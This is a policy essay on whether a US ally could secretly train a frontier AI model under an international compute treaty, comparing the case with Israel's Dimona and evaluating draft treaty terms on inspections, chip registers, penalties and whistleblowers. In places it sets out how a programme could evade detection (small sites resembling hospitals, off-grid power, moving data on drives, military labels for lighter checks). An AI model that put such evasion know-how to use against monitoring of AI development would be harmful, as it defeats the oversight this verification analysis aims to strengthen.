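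The yearly threefold improvement is the least certain of these assumptions. If the improvement were only twofold, the later run would need 2,500 chips and 3.5 megawatts. A secret team would benefit from better methods only if it discovered them or learned of them from others. The example also covers only a single successful run. A real programme would need more computing power for experiments, failed attempts and using the model.

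The smaller programme would also produce a model two years behind. If other developers kept increasing their compute while their methods improved, an ally that wanted to keep up would need a much larger site. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days would take a million of these chips and 1.4 gigawatts, more than all the data centres now operating in the Middle East. A country could therefore hide a programme more easily if it accepted an older level of performance. Such a model might be enough if the agreement banned a specific dangerous ability, but not if the ally wanted to lead.

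An ally might not need to hide any chips, only what it was doing with them. G42's 35,000 approved chips could complete the 10^25 run in just over eight days at the speed assumed here, and GB300s are considerably faster.

### What could expose it?

Chip records are the most obvious place to start looking for an undeclared programme. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). It has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, partly because it focused on sites large enough to confirm from public sources. A programme of ten thousand chips would use about 0.05 per cent of the total, so even a small gap in the records could hide it. Better control of sales would help, because governments that knew where every new chip went would have to search for hidden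 ones only once, when the agreement began.

The American government can learn much more than Epoch AI. It receives the monthly reports from the five newly restricted countries and keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Exporters must also obtain and keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But a patron that had agreed to an ally's programme would have no reason to share this information, just as Washington does not share what it knows about Israel's arsenal. Some records might come from the host country instead. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, though a government running a secret programme could exempt that programme from such a rule.

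Other countries could look for electricity use and heat without the patron's help. Nearly all the power a data centre uses becomes heat, which infrared satellite images may reveal, and its cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes it from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Investigators could check that many sites, and a 14-megawatt programme would be among them if its operator labelled the site as a data centre. A 1.6-megawatt site would be hard to tell from a hospital or a factory. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search becomes intractable as the minimum size falls.

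An operator could also generate its own electricity to keep the site off the public grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for a much larger programme than this one. But an ally with legitimate data centres would have little need for such measures, because satellites can help find an unknown building but cannot show which model is being trained in a known one.

Network traffic is a weak clue when all the chips are in one place, because the operator can bring in the training data on drives and take the finished model out the same way. Splitting the work among several small sites would avoid the need for a single conspicuous site, but would create heavy traffic between them. Encryption would hide the content of that traffic but not its volume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that progress in decentralised training makes it harder for inspectors to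 find undeclared sites. It suggests looking at the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment and checking declared sites for hidden rooms.

Insiders may be the greatest risk to the programme's secrecy. Mordechai Vanunu, who exposed Dimona, and Chang Hsien-yi, who exposed Taiwan's nuclear work, had each spent years inside those programmes. AI specialists change employers often and many work abroad, so a government would struggle to isolate them the way Israel isolated Dimona's staff. An insider might also copy the model itself, which would be much better evidence than Vanunu's photographs. But a programme of this size might need only a small team, and members with American security clearances could face the kind of penalties that keep officials quiet about Israel's nuclear weapons.

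A rival's intelligence service would search hardest for such a programme. China would have as much reason to expose work in an allied data centre as the Soviet Union had to report South Africa's test site. It would have to decide how much evidence to publish, because strong evidence could reveal its sources and Washington could dismiss anything weaker as propaganda. As with the Vela flash, the dispute could last a long time if the evidence were ambiguous and a government had reasons not to resolve it.

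The ally might also reveal its programme by releasing a surprisingly good product, though the product would show only that its developer had a capable model. The developer could say it had found a more efficient method or had trained its model on the output of another developer's model. A programme meant for intelligence or military work might never release a product.

| Evidence | 10,000 chips, 14 megawatts | 1,100 chips, 1.6 megawatts | Could others get it without the patron? |
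|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Useful if nearly complete | Easily lost in gaps | Only in part |
| Power and heat | Good for finding a hidden site | Poor | Yes |
| Network traffic | Weak unless the work is split up | Weak | Perhaps, through intelligence |
| Staff | Strong if someone talks | Strong, but fewer people know | Yes |
| Released products | Suggestive | Suggestive | Yes |

### How does this compare with plutonium?

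An undeclared AI programme would resemble Dimona in some ways. Both depend on specialised foreign goods that also have peaceful uses, and both can be hidden in an ordinary-looking facility. An inspector who sees only the declared part of either may be satisfied.

There are also important physical differences, and most of them make AI work easier to hide.

| | Plutonium at Dimona | AI training |
|---|---|---|
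| Amount needed | Four or five kilograms per weapon | Falls as training methods improve |
| Traces | Particles that inspectors can collect | Records that an operator can delete |
| Making another | Needs more plutonium | Copying a file |
| Useful life | Half-life of 24,000 years | May be outdated within a few years |
| Public proof | A nuclear test | Nothing comparable |

Inspectors would find a secret training run harder to detect than a secret reprocessing plant. Swipe samples could have exposed the plant at Dimona if Israel had let inspectors take them. But an inspector who arrived after a training run would find the same chips as before, running ordinary workloads, and the only evidence might be computer logs that the operator had controlled throughout.

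A bargain like Nixon's is harder to write for AI because there is no clear public equivalent of a nuclear test. Israel could promise not to test because everyone knew what a nuclear test was. An ally might promise not to release its model or admit to having it, but could still use it through other companies or in secret operations. Nobody has agreed which of these uses would count as "introducing" a forbidden system.

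Secrecy might not protect the site from attack either. In March 2026, strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit another in Bahrain because it helped American intelligence. A rival could bomb a suspected AI site, as Israel bombed the reactors in Iraq and Syria.

### Does the comparison with Israel fail?

The best argument against the comparison is that an ally would gain little from Israel's kind of opacity. Israel's weapons can deter enemies without being used, but an AI model is valuable mostly for the work it does. That work takes chips and electricity for as long as it continues, and others may notice its effects. There is no good evidence that a suspected but idle model would deter anyone.

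An ally that wanted such work done could probably buy it from an American company, whereas Israel had to make its own bomb because it could not buy one. An ally that built its own system would still depend on the United States in a way that Israel did not. When France held back uranium, Israel found another seller, but EnterpriseAM reports that no other company yet matches Nvidia's best chips for training. Today's chips will also soon fall behind, and American companies operate many of the data centres. On this view, a secret programme in an allied country would in effect be an American project located abroad, and Israel's history would be a poor guide to it.

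This argument is convincing about deterrence but less so about motive. An international limit might stop American companies from selling the most capable models, which would give an ally a reason to train its own. A government might also distrust a foreign supplier that could cut off its access in a crisis, much as Ben-Gurion distrusted foreign guarantees.

The United States might not use its control over chips to restrain an ally. Nixon didn't use the Phantom jets as leverage because of the political consequences, and cutting off the UAE would be expensive. The Emiratis have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American companies are building some of their largest overseas sites in the UAE. An Abu Dhabi firm has also bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether that deal influenced chip approvals. Mohammed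 Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies, and doubts that a change of party in Congress would reverse the relationship.

The United States would therefore have more power to stop an ally's AI programme than it had to stop Dimona, and would probably know about it sooner, so its consent would be more deliberate. In 1969 American officials could argue that Israel already had the bomb and that it was too late for pressure. That excuse would be much harder to use if the United States supplied the chips and could withhold the next generation.

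## Which treaty terms would make such tolerance harder?

A treaty can help other governments discover an undeclared capability and act on it, but it cannot make a government want to stop its ally. Published proposals for AI agreements do little to address this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political support for an agreement and leaves out enforcement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves for later research how countries should share power and handle violations. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the NPT, which never bound Israel.

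*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a much fuller draft. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the size of the secret run in the earlier example, and monitor those above 10^22. They would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop such work in countries that stayed out.

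The table matches six possible terms with the nuclear failures they answer.

| Term | Failure it answers | Could Washington alone shield an ally under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban training, not only release | Israel took "introduce" to mean test or announce | No |
| Independent inspectors | American scientists visited Dimona as guests | Yes, at undeclared sites |
| Duties that follow chips | Norway inspected its heavy water once | Only if the chips stay hidden |
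| A procedure for uncertain signals | Washington never settled the Vela question | Yes, after the first five days |
| Penalties that one government cannot waive | Presidents kept certifying Pakistan | Yes |
| Protection for people who report violations | Vanunu went to prison for 18 years | Not on paper |

### Ban the training itself

Scher and colleagues would ban training a forbidden model, not just releasing it, so an ally could not train one, keep it private and claim to have complied. They would also presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so an ally could not defend itself by claiming harmless intentions. Members could not fund, host or supply chips for prohibited research elsewhere, which would cover some of the work an American company might move abroad.

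The draft does not separately forbid holding a model that somebody else trained illegally, so an ally outside the agreement could train one and send its patron a copy. A ban on possession would close this gap, but it would need an exception for older models, because by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit, and anyone can download many of them.

A ban on training would make members give up useful models along with dangerous ones, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The main objection to such a ban is that training is much harder to detect than a release. The 1963 test ban left underground nuclear tests legal partly because they were harder to detect. But a ban on release alone would allow the bargain Nixon made with Meir, in which an ally tolerates a capability as long as it stays undeclared.

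### Send inspectors who do not answer to the patron

The draft is strong on declared data centres. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve in writing any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The agreement's technical agency would have to pass everything it learned to both governments. Washington therefore could not approve a run in Abu Dhabi without China knowing.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is weakest on undeclared sites, because a short-notice inspection would need the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first would consist of only the United States and China. If China suspected a hidden site in a country allied with the United States, Washington could block the inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters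 of its executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. With that rule, a council of two could stop an inspection only if both members objected. Even a good rule may go unused, however, since no member of the convention requested such an inspection in its first 25 years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that countries with weak intelligence services could trust the United States and China to check each other, because each would want to catch the other cheating. If the country being checked were an American ally, they would have to trust China alone. Washington would find it harder to dismiss an international agency's published findings than China's.

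Governments could start physical inspections now, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these are labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. This could expose a secret run at a declared site but does not address secret sites.

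Inspections would let Chinese officials into buildings full of American chips and customers' data. The draft treaty allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, which might make inspections easier to accept, but an ally could then call its secret programme military to qualify for them. The main objection is that great powers may refuse to sign a treaty that lets others search their allies' territory against their wishes.

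### Attach duties to the chips

Under the draft, members would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and would have to update the list every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. These duties would bind whoever held the chips, so they would not depend on the seller's willingness to check.

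An ally that stayed out of the agreement, as Israel stayed out of the NPT, normally would not be able to buy chips. A member that stocked up and then left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its clusters. The NPT requires only three months' notice and does not make a departing country give up what it has built.

The 16-chip limit is meant to make secret training impractically slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need less than three days, so inspectors would also have to monitor how declared chips were used.

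A complete register of chips would be expensive to keep, and it would also be a list of targets, a serious drawback for Gulf states whose data centres have already been attacked. The main objection is that a register covers only the chips somebody has found. Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to track down existing chips, but an ally's police would be very unlikely to expose their own government. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide a large cluster under the sea.

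### Decide in advance how to handle doubt

Under the draft, any member could raise a suspicion. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the case would go to the council, where a patron could block any finding against its ally.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then use more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the inquiry. Governments could also impose partial penalties to deter a country from splitting one serious violation into many doubtful ones.

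Starting gently makes sense because most alarms would probably be false. If inspectors checked 1,000 honest data centres a year and wrongly suspected 1 per cent of them, they would have ten false alarms to investigate, perhaps alongside one real violation.

Pausing a single site would be affordable. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, idling ten thousand chips would cost about $480,000 a day. The main objection is that rivals could complain repeatedly to disrupt each other's work or learn each other's secrets. The draft partly addresses this by limiting short-notice inspections to 20 per country each year.

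If a treaty does not require anyone to publish a conclusion, a patron could leave an awkward question open, as Washington did with the Vela flash. The treaty could require the technical agency to report by a fixed date, giving its estimate of the odds that a nuclear test took place and any dissenting views.

### Take away the patron's waiver

Most penalties in the draft depend on the council, which would decide by consensus whether a member had broken the rules, whether to take away its hardware and whether to call for sanctions. A patron could therefore protect its ally more easily than American presidents protected Pakistan, since they had to submit a certification to Congress every year.

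*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) raises the possibility of permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI nations. These nations may not join without such privileges, but they are also the most likely to have allies they want to shield.

A treaty can get around a veto by making the penalty automatic and requiring a vote to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. Once a participant formally complained, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. European governments used this procedure in 2025 over the objections of Russia and China, which then refused to recognise the sanctions. The procedure could not make either country enforce them.

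Locks built into chips could work without the patron's cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention, as an option outside their main draft, chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep running. If one government withheld approval, the ally's chips would stop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests guarding against abuse by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect a country from a hostile shutdown, but it would also let a patron keep its ally's chips running by refusing to approve a shutdown.

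Automatic penalties would leave less room for diplomacy and could punish an honest mistake. The United States would probably object most to losing its discretion. Congress has often let presidents waive penalties even under its own non-proliferation laws, and Washington is unlikely to let China switch off American-built data centres.

### Protect people who report violations

The NPT does not protect informants from their own governments. The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials who reported a violation in good faith, along with their families. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented such reports, require members to offer asylum and make retaliation a violation too. Covering officials matters because some of the patron's own staff would know about the programme. An American official could, on paper, report an ally's secret data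 centre without being punished.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a way for people under surveillance to report safely. Employers would regularly send staff to an office secured by the inspectors, for visits of equal length, so nobody could tell which of them had reported something. There, staff could check their employer's declarations on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. They might spot a false entry even if they didn't know what it concealed.

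Large AI projects have many potential informants. Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4. But a secret programme might need only a small team, and fewer people still as AI takes over more of the work. Offering informants rewards or asylum could also tempt people to invent violations. The main objection is that governments would see a clause protecting informants as a licence for spying and would not let their officials decide which secrets to reveal.

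### Would a patron let its ally be attacked?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats between rivals. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

Scher and colleagues would include a similar threat in their treaty. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could hack, seize or destroy hardware used to develop superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacking member would not need the council's approval first, so a patron could not veto the attack. Scher and colleagues cite Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran as one precedent.

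A patron would probably not stand aside, though. If China bombed a secret site in the UAE, it would destroy work that Washington had approved and American chips, perhaps in an American company's building. The promise not to retaliate covers only measured attacks that meet the treaty's conditions. The council would review the attack, but the attacker and the patron would both have to agree on the verdict.

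A patron that had consented to a client's AI programme, and perhaps shared its models, would have much more reason to respond to an attack on it than France had when Israel destroyed the French-supplied reactor in Iraq. France did not retaliate, but it was not Iraq's military protector and did not want Iraq to have a bomb.

Covert sabotage is a more believable threat. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010. An ally and its patron would both find it hard to protest against such an attack without admitting that the ally had a secret programme. The damage might not last, because the ally could restore its AI model from a copy and the patron could replace the chips. The threat may be most useful if it persuades a patron to restrain its ally before a rival acts.

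### Is some silence the price of an agreement?

An agreement containing all six terms might never come into force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not yet exist. The NPT came into force with Israel outside it, and Israel's silence probably made it easier for Egypt to ratify. If the United States would refuse any agreement that exposed an ally, a limit with one unspoken exception might be safer than no limit.

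However, a government can keep information from the public and still share it with a rival. Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear sites in a classified agreement. Scher and colleagues outline a possible path to their treaty that includes a similar stage, in which the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including purpose, hardware and data centres. If these disclosures also covered allies, China would know about an exception and could bargain over it. The ally's neighbours would still have no say, just as Egypt had none in 1969.

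The case for silence would be stronger if negotiating records showed that governments had rejected public declarations but accepted confidential ones. It would also be stronger if neighbours observed the limits while a suspected programme remained unacknowledged and did not grow. It would be much weaker if rivals responded with secret programmes of their own.
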